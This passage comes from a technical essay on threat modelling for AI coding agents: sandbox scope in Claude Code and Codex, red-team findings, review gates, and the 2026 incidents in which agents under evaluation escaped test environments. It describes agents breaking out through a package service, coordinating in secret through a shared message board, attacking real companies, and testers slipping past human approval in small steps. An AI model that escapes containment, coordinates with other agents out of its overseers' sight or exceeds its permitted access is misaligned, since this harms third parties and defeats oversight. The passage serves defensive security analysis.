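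The token did not restrict network access. Windows Firewall could have done so, but it needs an administrator's permission, which Wiesen wanted to avoid. The prototype instead set environment variables that directed network traffic to a dead address. Every child process inherited these variables, but any of them could ignore the variables and open its own connection. Wiesen called the protection "advisory" and judged it too weak even for non-malicious programs, since some do not read the variables.

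The firewall did not suit the prototype because it could not apply a rule to the artificial identity in a token, and a rule against Python would also have blocked the developer's own Python programs. In the current design, commands run as one of two new Windows users, and the firewall blocks outgoing connections for one of them. A child process keeps its parent's user identity, so the rule also covers the install script and the compiler. The drawbacks are that setup needs an administrator's permission, a second program has to start each command as the new user, and that user needs read access to folders such as the developer's profile.

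Claude Code sets similar variables on Linux and macOS to direct commands to its proxy, but there the operating system also blocks every other route, so a program that ignores the variables fails to connect. A threat model that records only "traffic goes through a proxy" would not distinguish this design from the weaker one, in which a program can bypass the proxy by ignoring the variables.

Wiesen's article explains OpenAI's reasoning in detail but reports no tests by outsiders. The sample settings in OpenAI's security documentation still include an "unelevated" mode on Windows as well as the "elevated" one, so a team has to record which mode each developer uses.

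### What the Claude Code and Codex sandboxes cover

| Surface | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| File tools | Outside, under permission rules | Inside |
| Shell commands and their descendants | Inside when the sandbox is on | Inside by default |
| Local tool servers | Outside, with the user's full access | Not stated in the documentation; outside, according to Bolin |
| Hooks | Outside, with the user's full access | Not stated |
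| Sub-agents | Their shell commands are inside, under the parent's settings | Inherit the parent's policy, which a custom agent can override |

A team should test the "not stated" cells rather than assume an answer. It should also test the entry for Codex's file tools. OpenAI writes that the sandbox applies to spawned commands and "not just to Codex's built-in file operations", which implies that it covers both, but Bolin described it as covering only the shell tool.

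The first row can mislead a careful developer using Claude Code. Anthropic notes that a sandbox rule against reading a folder does not stop the Read tool, because the file tools follow separate permission rules. If a developer blocked a folder of keys only in the sandbox settings, the rule would stop the install script from reading it but not the agent's file tools.

Hooks and local tool servers matter more because they are separate programs that run with the developer's full access. If a sandboxed command could edit the files that define them, it could make code run outside the sandbox. Claude Code therefore denies sandboxed commands write access to those files, and Codex makes its settings folder in the project read-only. NVIDIA treats this protection as mandatory, along with limits on outgoing connections and on writing outside the project folder.

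A developer can bring everything inside one boundary by running all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, which is still a research preview. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends this for unattended work without permission prompts, and says the shell sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended runs.

Sub-agents in Claude Code run in the same process as their parent and share its sandbox settings. In Codex, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a sub-agent inherits the current policy, including changes the developer has made during the session. A developer can also define a custom agent with its own sandbox mode and tool servers. OpenAI's example is a read-only agent, which has less authority than its parent, but OpenAI does not state that an override can only reduce authority, so the threat model should list each custom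 agent separately.

Defaults and exceptions also affect what the table means in practice. Claude Code's sandbox is off until somebody turns it on, and it doesn't run on native Windows. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default falls back to running commands without the sandbox. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside. Some modes require the developer to approve the retry, but it runs without a prompt in the most permissive mode or when a rule already permits the command. Administrators can turn off both the retry and the fallback. A company that wants to record shell commands as covered has to configure these settings first.

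Published scope statements also change. An earlier edition, Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, listed only file tools and computer use (where the agent controls the screen) as outside the sandbox. The current edition adds local tool servers, hooks and several kinds of helper program. The earlier edition also stated that sandboxed commands could not launch Windows programs from Linux running inside Windows. According to the current one, that block depends on the optional seccomp filter. Either the product or the description may have changed, but a team that copied the earlier text into its threat model would now have an inaccurate one.

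### Processes that are not descendants

The install script and the compiler are descendants of the agent's shell, so they inherit its sandbox restrictions. Other programs can act on the agent's behalf even though the shell never started them.

A service such as a database or Docker may already be running when the session begins. It has its own user identity, files and network access, and it carries out a sandboxed command's request with its own authority, much as Hardy's compiler did. Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket effectively gives a command access to the host computer. The default settings block most routes of this kind. On Linux, for example, a sandboxed command in Claude Code cannot connect directly to a server that the developer is running. However, Docker commands don't work in the sandbox, and Anthropic suggests listing the necessary ones as exceptions, which then run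 with the developer's full access. Developers are therefore likely to make exceptions for one of the most powerful services on their computers.

A scheduled job starts from the operating system's scheduler and inherits the scheduler's limits, so the sandbox cannot restrict the job when it runs. The sandbox may be able to prevent a command from creating a job, and Claude Code does protect its own file of scheduled tasks. However, an agent can also affect a job that already exists. If a nightly job runs a test script from the project folder, editing that script changes what the job does.

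Remote builds run on another computer, where the developer's operating system can't restrict them. Many companies have a build service that automatically compiles and tests each new branch. An agent with permission to write a branch could therefore run programs with the build service's credentials and network access. Those programs' actions are part of the agent's reachable authority, as described in the previous section, even though its grant mentions only the branch.

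A program that outlives the session, such as a test server the agent started in the background, is a descendant and keeps its restrictions until it exits, even if the harness has closed. But nobody reads its output, and the developer may not know it exists. When a developer changes the permitted folders in Claude Code, the change applies from the next command, so a program that is already running presumably keeps the old permissions. Approval of a new host normally lasts for the rest of the session, and the proxy checks each connection as it happens, so a program that was already running could probably use the new host too.

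| Process | What limits it | What the threat model must record |
|---|---|---|
| Service already running | The service's own account and settings | Which services a sandboxed command can contact, how each one identifies the caller, what it can do, and which settings or exceptions open the route |
| Scheduled job | The scheduler and the job's account | Who can create or change jobs, which jobs run files that the agent can edit, and when each job expires |
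| Remote build | The build service | Which events start a build, which files determine its commands, what credentials and network access it has, and who approves it |
| Program that outlives the session | The restrictions in force when it started, plus any checks at a proxy | What it is for, who owns it, its latest permitted end time, and what stops it |

For every program, the analyst should ask what starts it and whose authority it uses. For programs on the developer's computer, a quick way to answer is to check whether they descend from the shell, but a diagram that included only those descendants would omit the scheduler and the build service. A log of running processes can later reveal programs that nobody recorded, at least on computers the company controls.

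### What NVIDIA's red team found

NVIDIA's red team spent six months assessing agents, from simple coding tools to always-on assistants, most of them connected to a chat service. NVIDIA reports that the exploitable ones typically had the same faults: no control over who could use the agent, tools that ran arbitrary code, no limits on outgoing connections, and secrets in plain text.

To control command execution, the developers had often relied on a second language model to judge commands, a list of permitted commands, or the agent's own judgement. The testers found that all of these offered limited protection. Coding agents routinely install libraries and run tests, so a reviewing model tends to accept such commands, even though installing a package can run any code its author included. They also found that removing the shell was not always enough, because an agent with only file tools could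 sometimes write a file that another program would later run.

Where the developers had properly restricted outgoing connections, the testers had to work entirely through conversation with the agent, which was slower and less reliable. They had to restart sessions when the agent began to refuse, and get past filters on its output.

The testers found tokens in environment variables, code repositories, command histories and settings files. Network limits sometimes stopped them from sending these secrets out directly, but the agent revealed several in its chat replies, which were also an outgoing connection. For Release 1, the equivalent flow runs from the harness to the developer, who already has the keys. That flow would become a serious leak if the company let strangers talk to the agent, for example through a support channel.

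These findings are good evidence that such faults occur and that network limits hinder a skilled attacker. NVIDIA does not report how many agents it tested or how many had each fault, so the findings are weak evidence of how common the faults are. It also does not report a controlled comparison of the same agent with and without network limits. The finding on access control applies less to a coding agent that only one developer can reach, but an install script that runs unseen code poses the same problem there.

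NVIDIA's recommendations conflict with the two products on whether approvals should carry over. NVIDIA argues that an approval to cross a boundary should never apply to later actions, because an attacker could exploit it. In Claude Code, a developer who approves a host normally approves it for the whole session, including every install script that runs afterwards. NVIDIA also acknowledges the risk that developers will approve requests mechanically, which is the main reason Anthropic and OpenAI give for having a sandbox. Claude Code's automatic mode is a compromise. A second model reviews each command together with the hosts it needs, and an approved host is open only to that command while it runs. However, this relies on a language model's judgement, which is the kind of control that NVIDIA's testers repeatedly defeated.

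## Why a model approved at one release misses later capabilities

A review gate is a point in development where someone must approve a system before work or release can continue. Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which the company has required its teams to follow since 2004, includes one. According to Microsoft's *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, a team independent of the developers must carry out a Final Security Review before the software ships.

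In *Simplified Implementation of the Microsoft SDL*, Microsoft (2010) describes a version for other companies, with 16 mandatory activities. Five of them matter most for threat models:

1. At the start, the team negotiates quality gates, the minimum standards for each phase, and a security advisor from outside the team approves them.
2. A risk assessment decides which parts of the project need threat models. It also sets the scope of fuzz testing, which feeds a program malformed input to make it fail.
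3. During design, the team models the threats to those parts.
4. When the code is complete, the team reviews the threat models again.
5. Before release, the advisor conducts the Final Security Review, which usually examines the threat models, any requests for exceptions, the output of testing tools, and the team's performance against the quality gates.

The advisor then approves the release, approves it with some problems logged for the next release, or refuses. If the advisor refuses, the team must meet the requirements or ask senior executives to decide. Microsoft warns teams not to use the final review to catch up on activities they forgot.

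An advisor who approves a release certifies that the team has met its security requirements, which is a narrower claim than saying the product is secure. The approval is based on the code, documents and test results that existed at the time of the review. If the risk assessment did not call for a threat model of some part, the advisor can properly approve the release even though nobody has considered what could go wrong in that part.

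### The argument and the example agent

The case against relying on an old approval has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A review approves the system as its documents describe it on a certain date.
2. Later releases add surfaces that are absent from that description.
3. Release checks test the system against the description.
4. Therefore, an added surface can pass every release check without anyone examining it.

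The argument also depends on the unstated premise that nobody updates the description between releases. The conclusion is only that a surface *can* get through, since a tester might still find it by luck.

For Release 1, the company reviewed three of the example agent's surfaces: the file tools, the shell and the processes the shell starts. Suppose it repeats its Release 1 tests before every later release. At Release 3, the file tools still block access to files outside the project folder, and the sandbox still keeps spawned processes from accessing the developer's keys. Every bug found through the 63 STRIDE questions is still closed, and the test report shows a 100% pass rate.

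None of those tests covers the tool server, the remote service, the sub-agents, the background jobs or the persistent memory. These five of the eight surfaces have had no review, so coverage is at most 37.5%. Counting STRIDE questions instead gives a higher figure of about 62%, or 63 of at least 101. The pass rate is still 100%, as it was at Release 1, so a manager who looked only at that number could not tell that anything had changed.

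### How far the premises hold

The first premise is true of any one-off approval, almost by definition. With agents, the description can go out of date even sooner than the argument assumes. Tool servers can change during a session, and Kraishan's census found that silent changes between versions are common. The system may therefore differ from the one the reviewers approved even before the company ships its next release.

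The second premise is plausible for any agent still gaining features, but it omits changes to existing surfaces. Claude Code has a strict sandbox mode, which stops the agent from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic, before version 2.1.260 this mode also sandboxed commands that the developer typed into the session, but now it does so only in certain kinds of session. Version 2.1.285 made the sandbox harder to weaken, because a project's own files can no longer turn the retry back on after a developer has turned it off in their user settings. Neither change added a surface, but either could make a statement in an approved threat model false.

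The way companies plan their tests gives good support for the third premise. Microsoft has teams derive their fuzz testing from the program's intended use and its specifications. In *Threat Models Improve Your Security Process*, Howard recommends using the threat model to decide which code to review and fuzz first. A surface missing from both the specifications and the threat model will probably get less testing, or none.

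Some checks do not depend on the description. Static analysis tools read source code without running it, and can find mistakes in undocumented components. Microsoft's flow chart of the SDL also includes an instruction to fuzz *all* program interfaces. But these checks mostly find coding errors. If the developers of Release 3 deliberately gave every sub-agent all of its parent's permissions, the code would work as they intended and static analysis would find no error. The premise therefore holds best for checks that look for design flaws.

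A bigger problem for the argument is that the SDL already addresses later changes with a second look at the threat models. Microsoft calls this step critical because applications commonly "deviate significantly" from their specifications. In a keynote at an OWASP conference, Lipner (2010) said its purpose was to ensure that design-stage assumptions and protections are still relevant. Microsoft's *Learn about security and privacy by design* states that the company keeps up-to-date threat models for all major service components and features. If the example company had done this for each release, the description would have included all eight surfaces and the argument would have failed.

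The argument therefore applies to companies that treat one approval as lasting, or that repeat the tests without repeating the analysis. It is not an objection to review gates themselves. None of these documents reports how often teams fail to repeat the analysis, so it is hard to say how common the problem is.

Even a company that follows the SDL could miss something in two ways. A team might not regard persistent memory as a "major" feature, since it is only a file of notes. A team might also pass over an old component whose code hasn't changed, since the second look concentrates on changes to the design and the code.

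National guidance has started to put more emphasis on what happens after the first release. In December 2025, NIST published a draft update to its Secure Software Development Framework that added one practice on continuous improvement and another on robust and reliable updates. The continuous improvement practice concerns an organisation's development processes, which a company could improve every year and still have an old threat model for a product.

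### IDEsaster: old features and a new actor

An integrated development environment (IDE) is a code editor with built-in tools for running and testing software. Security researcher Ari Marzouk spent six months looking for flaws in IDEs that include an AI agent and in the coding assistants that plug into them. The Hacker News reported in December 2025 that he had found more than 30, which he named IDEsaster. They affected products including Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro.dev, GitHub Copilot, Zed.dev, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. Twenty-four had CVE identifiers, which the security industry uses to catalogue known flaws.

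The vendors made fewer different mistakes than the total suggests. Ten of the CVE identifiers in the article belong to three weaknesses that appeared in several products, and Marzouk said multiple attacks worked against every AI IDE he tested. This repetition suggests that competing companies had made the same assumption.

Marzouk argues that the vendors "effectively ignore the base software (IDE) in their threat model". In his view, they treated the editor's features as safe because those features had been there for years. For most of that time, a person decided when to use them. Once the editor contained an agent, the agent could use the same features, and a stranger's text could influence when it did.

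This explanation is partly an inference, because Marzouk tested products and the article quotes no vendor's threat model. Some vendors may have considered the base editor and wrongly decided to trust it, rather than forgetting it. The article lists Claude Code as having addressed two of the three weaknesses with a security warning, so Anthropic may have regarded that part of the risk as the developer's to manage. Either way, the reason for trusting the editor had been that a person was in control, and vendors needed to check that reason again when they added an agent.

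Separate reviews of the agent and the editor could easily have missed the problem. Two of the three weaknesses worked only if the agent could change project files without asking, which it could by default. Someone reviewing the agent would see editing project files as its normal job, and someone reviewing the editor would find it just as normal for the editor to act on what those files contain. Hernan and colleagues' warning about joined systems applies here.

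IDEsaster shows that the second premise is too narrow, because a release can add an actor as well as a surface. A team that listed everything new in its first release with an agent would have included the agent and its tools, but not an editor feature that had been unchanged for years. Tymshare's compiler became a confused deputy in much the same way, when its permissions changed without any change to its code.

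The example agent has this problem too. The shell's code is the same in Release 2 as in Release 1, but anyone who can file a bug report can now supply text that leads to a command. The company's reviewers approved the shell assuming that such text could come only from the developer, the project folder and the code host. The three reviewed surfaces therefore need another review too, and 37.5% is a generous coverage estimate. Marzouk recommends a principle he calls "Secure for AI", under which designers consider how people could abuse a product's AI components over time.

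### Whether existing categories cover small additions

A defender of the original approval could argue that most additions are small and belong to categories the team has already analysed. A sub-agent is another process, persistent memory is another data store, and STRIDE has categories for threats to both.

This is true, but a STRIDE category only prompts the analyst to ask a question, such as whether an attacker could tamper with persistent memory. Someone still has to find the answer, and the answer for an older component may not apply to a newer one. For example, the harness checks every path that the file tools try to open, which protects files outside the project folder. The same check would not stop the agent from saving a hostile sentence in its own notes and acting on it a week later.

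The objection is sound when the new part has the same inputs, authority, lifetime and controls as a part the team has already reviewed. If Release 2 had added only a tool for renaming files in the project folder, with the same path check, the team could have added a test and relied on its earlier analysis.

The categories can also become outdated. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (April 2025) introduced a list of ways agents fail, which the company called "a first iteration". Microsoft's red team started from failures in the company's own agents, asked groups across the company to check the list, and interviewed outside developers. The team separated failures unique to agents from those already known in other AI systems.

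The second edition appeared in June 2026. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes seven added categories.

| Added category | What goes wrong | Relation to the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A tampered plug-in or tool description changes the agent's behaviour through plain language, with no change to any program | Microsoft calls it novel |
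| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal | Separated from "agent compromise" |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | An agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the agent in charge does not check | Not stated, though the 2025 edition included impersonation |
| Visual attacks on computer-use agents | Something on the screen looks harmless to a person but carries instructions for the agent | No meaningful precedent |
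| Session context contamination | Material from early in a session biases the agent's later steps | Not stated |
| MCP and plug-in abuse | An attacker exploits the way these protocols describe and trust tools | Extends "function compromise", which predates the protocols' wide use |
| Capability and architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, the structure of its prompt or its rules for asking approval | Not stated |

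Microsoft gives four reasons for the revision. Open-source agents spread faster than security specialists were ready for; an audit of OpenClaw, for example, found 512 vulnerabilities shortly after its launch in January 2026. MCP became the usual way to connect models to tools, and 99 CVEs for MCP-related software followed in 2025. Computer-use agents, which operate software through its screen, moved from research into products. Finally, the red team had spent 12 months testing deployed agents.

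The revision partly supports the objection. A team using the 2025 edition could have filed goal hijacking under agent compromise and probably asked some of the right questions. It would have had no category for visual attacks, but that would have mattered only if its agent looked at a screen. A list of categories is therefore most likely to miss a threat when a team gives its agent a new kind of capability.

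The red team's results point the same way, although Microsoft's article describes their frequency only in words.

| Failure | Microsoft's description | Named in the 2025 edition? |
|---|---|---|
| Getting around human approval | The most consistently exploited, at "very high frequency" | Yes |
| Prompt injection through outside content | "High frequency" | Yes |
| Memory poisoning | "High frequency", often combined with prompt injection | Yes |
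| Session context contamination | "Highly effective" and difficult to detect | No |
| Capability disclosure | Important in "many" of the attacks with the highest impact | No |

Microsoft does not say how many agents the team tested, how many attacks it tried or how many succeeded. "Very high" could mean 60% of attempts or 95%, so nobody can compare it with a later year's result. Microsoft also writes that some of the predictions behind the first edition proved false in the tests, but does not say which. The results are still useful as a rough ranking by people who attacked real products for a year.

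The most common failures in that ranking were ones the 2025 edition had named. Teams that suffered them mostly needed better controls rather than a longer list. The added categories matter more for severe attacks, because testers often had to learn how an agent worked before they could do serious damage, and in many cases they could learn this just by asking the agent.

The testers also got past human approval by taking small steps that didn't clearly need review individually, although the combined result did. A series of releases can get past a review gate in the same way. Connecting a bug tracker and letting the agent keep notes each look like minor changes, but together they allow a sentence in a stranger's bug report to influence the agent weeks later.

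### General rules and the point of enforcement

A company can avoid some of these problems by approving a rule, such as "every process runs in the sandbox", instead of a list of processes. Nobody then has to predict which processes a later release will start. This works well for programs that descend from a shell command, because they inherit its restrictions. For example, a package's install script could switch compilers without anyone having to update the threat model.

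However, a rule covers a new surface only if that surface passes through the point where software enforces the rule. Claude Code's shell sandbox enforces its rule when a shell command starts, so it misses four items on Anthropic's list: local tool servers, hooks, plug-in monitors and language servers (programs that supply information about code). The statement "every process runs in the sandbox" in a threat model would become false when a developer installed a plug-in with a monitor, even if the sandbox worked perfectly.

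If the example company relied on this rule and enforced it at the shell, the results for the five unreviewed surfaces would be as follows.

| Surface | Does the rule cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tool server | No | The harness contacts it directly |
| Remote service | No | It runs on another company's computers |
| Sub-agents | Partly | Their shell commands pass through the sandbox, but their file edits and messages do not |
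| Background jobs | Yes, if the shell started them | They keep their restrictions until they exit |
| Persistent memory | No | It is data, so there is no process to restrict |

The rule fully covers one surface at most. Even there, it limits what a background job can reach but not how long the job runs.

Enforcing limits around the whole agent, by running it in a container or virtual machine, helps with local programs. Those limits would not cover a remote service, and the agent could still read a hostile sentence stored in its persistent memory.

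Protection also depends on when the rules are enforced. Anthropic's sandbox runtime protects certain files that could make other programs run later, such as shell start-up files. On macOS, it checks each write as it happens, so it also protects a repository that the agent creates during the session. On Linux, it lists the protected files once, at launch, so it misses anything the session creates afterwards, just as a one-off security review misses later changes. Anthropic therefore advises developers on Linux to inspect whatever an unattended session created.

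Other rules depend on how a component is labelled. According to OpenAI, Codex always asks for approval before it calls a tool labelled as destructive. If the author of a new tool left out that label, this rule would not apply, no matter how much the tool could delete. By contrast, Codex's network rules apply to every program that a command starts, regardless of how the program is labelled.

General rules are still the best reply to the argument that an approved model misses later capabilities, because they can protect against programs that nobody foresaw. Reviewers should approve each rule along with the point where it is enforced and a list of what bypasses it. At the next release, the team can check whether each new part passes through that point, which takes much less time than a full review. The full review can then concentrate on the parts that do not pass through it and on the harm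 that a part could do within the rules.

### Stale assurance in computer-use agents

A threat model can also go out of date when the company releases nothing at all. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, survey research on agents that operate browsers, desktops and phones, and use the term "stale assurance" for safety evidence that no longer matches the system. They separate three sources of change after release:

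- The model changes when its developer retrains it or alters its policies.
- The environment changes when somebody redesigns a page, adds a permission prompt or reorders the steps of a task.
- The ecosystem changes when other people update the plug-ins, skills and registries that the agent uses.

Suppose a company tests a shopping agent and finds that it always stops at a shop's confirmation page before paying. The shop later removes that page to make buying quicker. The company still has a record of a successful test, but the agent no longer works under the conditions in which it passed. Defences can become outdated too. Chen and colleagues point out that attack-detection software helps only while it keeps up with changes in interfaces and attacks.

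The survey concludes that without new evaluations after each change, old controls can decay faster than the people responsible notice. This is a reasonable inference, but the direct evidence is thin. It comes from the survey's reading of two benchmarks, TimeWarp and Risky-Bench, and the survey says only that they "suggest" more realistic tests reveal failures that static tests miss. The survey includes no experiment of its own and does not estimate how quickly assurance decays, so a company cannot use it to decide whether to retest weekly or yearly.

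Chen and colleagues also distinguish where a failure appears from where it began. If the Release 3 agent copies a private ticket into a public branch, the immediate cause will look like a bad decision by the model. The earlier mistake was to connect the bug tracker in Release 2 without a review, and retraining the model would leave that connection in place. For failures that begin after release, the survey recommends comparing versions, checking the list of installed extensions, and holding back updates until the agent has passed its tests again. A company can hold back updates to its own model and plug-ins, but not changes to somebody else's website.

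## The 2026 agent incidents: which boundaries had been assumed

In 2026, agents at several AI developers broke into other organisations' computers from test environments that the developers believed were closed. Most of these agents were taking cybersecurity tests, which measure how well a model can attack computers. Developers run these tests with some of the usual safeguards switched off, so containment depends mainly on the test environment.

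### Three faults

An agent can get past a boundary because of three different faults, and each has its own remedy.

| Fault | Example from the coding agent | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing surface: the threat model does not mention the route | A background job sends out a file, and nobody had considered background jobs | Add the surface and decide how to control it |
| Misconfigured control: the threat model lists a control, but its settings are wrong | The credential for the bug tracker should permit only searching and updating, but it also permits deleting | Correct the setting and check it before each run |
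| Insufficient control: the control works as designed, and the agent gets through anyway | A program escapes from a correctly configured sandbox through an unknown flaw in the kernel | Strengthen the control or add an independent one |

To classify a fault, an investigator needs to know whether the threat model named the route and, if it did, whether the control's settings matched the intended ones. One incident can involve several faults. If staff have seen a route but nobody has added it to the threat model, the surface is still missing from the model, although the company has less of an excuse.

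### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. Between 11 and 13 July, agents running on these two models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

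According to OpenAI's August technical report, each test run had its own container without direct internet access. Agents installed software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran on its own network so that the containers would not have to contact public registries.

The limit on internet access was a listed control, and it partly worked. On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then got out by exploiting flaws in Artifactory, the package service. Artifactory had become a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler, because it could contact addresses that the containers could not and did so at an agent's request.

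This control is insufficient because the flaw that agents used in July was previously unknown. But OpenAI already had reason to doubt Artifactory. Agents had reached the internet through it by 26 May, and an internal team noticed disallowed internet access around that time. In late June, other agents gained administrator rights over it. The assumption that Artifactory would only deliver packages had therefore failed at least twice before the July tests began.

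OpenAI also ran a service that gave some agents controlled access to web content. On 26 May, agents used it to create a repository on Hugging Face's site, with access tokens that were already exposed on the public internet. OpenAI does not state whether the service should have blocked such requests, so it is unclear whether a setting was wrong or the design allowed too much. The company has found no link between this episode and the July breach.

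### The message board between isolated agents

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents were using a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

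The agents used Artifactory as a message board. An agent with only the permissions needed to install packages could create folders there that other agents could see, so the agents put messages in the folder names without having to break into anything.

Each agent could do more because the agents shared what they found. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them to the board. The next day, after agents had found and reproduced a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, hundreds of others stopped their own work and joined in. METR judges that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. A threat model covering one agent at a time would have underestimated the access each agent could gain, since a credential found by any agent became available to all of them.

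There is fairly good evidence that nobody had modelled this channel. OpenAI's list of the risks its network controls were meant to address includes uncontrolled outgoing connections, prohibited destinations and poor visibility of a model's network activity, but not communication between agents. OpenAI had also given many workloads the same Artifactory credential, which suggests it was not trying to keep them apart. According to METR, Artifactory is not explicitly designed to isolate its users from one another.

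The evidence is not conclusive, because OpenAI wrote that list after the incident and its report does not include its threat model. The company clearly intended some separation, since it gave each run its own container. It also has an official tool for collaboration between agents, so it had considered communication between agents in general. The designers most likely thought separate containers were enough and overlooked the service that the containers shared. If so, the board was a surface missing from the threat model.

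The boundary between agents was still missing after OpenAI's staff had seen agents communicate. An internal team observed an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, responders to a security alert traced suspicious network activity to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use made Artifactory unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential and restricted the requests that agents could make. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

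Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. "Failed to act on" describes the message board better than "missed". OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or understand its significance, although other staff had seen it. The July repairs appear to have targeted the agents' administrator rights and internet access. A simple, direct test of isolation would have been to have one container leave a harmless note on Artifactory and another try to read it.

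Such a test should also cover runs that do not overlap in time. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, and used it to regain administrator access.

### How OpenAI traced the breach and what it changed

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by Artifactory accounts. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in.

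| Problem | OpenAI's changes |
|---|---|
| Agents could communicate through a shared service | It removed Artifactory from the research environment and is making unauthorised coordination between agents a reason to escalate |
| Agents reached the internet through a permitted service | It runs high-risk code in virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network controls |
| Staff saw warnings and let tests continue | Monitors examine the models' reasoning and actions, with the aim of notifying staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes |

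OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR's investigation did not cover safeguards or remedies, so OpenAI is the only source for this claim. An alert would also have needed a better response than the one in June, so the rule about pausing is at least as important as the monitors.

### Anthropic's tests at Irregular

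OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. All six involved environments from Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. The prompts told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it could reach the internet.

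Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by then had noticed the intrusion.

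Anthropic attributes the open connection to both a misconfiguration and a "misunderstanding" with its partner, which could be different faults. Someone responsible for closing the connection may simply have got the setting wrong, or each company may have expected the other to close or check it, which is the double exclusion described in the section on scope. Neither company says in its account who was responsible. Irregular now plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers, so an unclear division of work was probably part of the cause.

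A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Since April, Anthropic had been running a company-wide security programme and had moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. The programme did not cover evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". A control had therefore been misconfigured, leaving open a connection that was supposed to be closed, and the environment where the tests ran was outside the scope of the security programme.

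Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. It resumed them with a set of practices for its partners:

- The environment has no internet access by default, and the partner verifies this before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape from the environment, under close human supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox.
- The partner confirms that each task has a solution.
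- The prompt states which targets and actions are in scope.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and ends any run that leaves the agreed scope.

The requirement for a solution exists because agents often look for other routes when they cannot complete a task. OpenAI's data supports this. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model has solved are 22% of the 898 total, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

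Anthropic also wants partners to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the connection is open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real computers as part of the simulation.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had caused in January. The July review had covered runs in which Anthropic believed that Claude could have reached the internet. It relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had access. The company found them in August while gathering material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and sub-agents' logs, and found no other incident of similar severity. A review can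 repeat the mistake it is meant to find if its scope depends on where people believe a connection exists.

METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents. It published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but the Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes that report as separate from METR's work on the hacking incidents.

### Irregular's other customers

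Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that a few of its customers were affected and attributes their disclosures to one underlying issue, which arose in a single test scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report, which describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents. Irregular's account also came before Anthropic disclosed the fourth, since Johnson (2026) covered that account on 17 August in *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. One wrong setting could still explain all the incidents if the scenarios shared an environment, but the two accounts do not establish that.

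Irregular normally checks that a fictional company's name does not belong to a real one. In this case it missed a little-known website. It now plans to repeat the check before each run, because someone can register a matching name after the designers have finished.

The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts in full would have had less than a 10% chance of finding an incident. Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts.

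Meta's case looks similar. According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta confirmed that its evaluator's misconfiguration gave the model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access, and that the model exploited a weakness at an unnamed company. The Information also reported that the model altered that company's internal environment, but Meta had not confirmed this. Google's case also involved Irregular, but Irregular's account does not name Google or describe what Google's model did, so it does not support classifying the case separately.

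### Two cases with different boundaries

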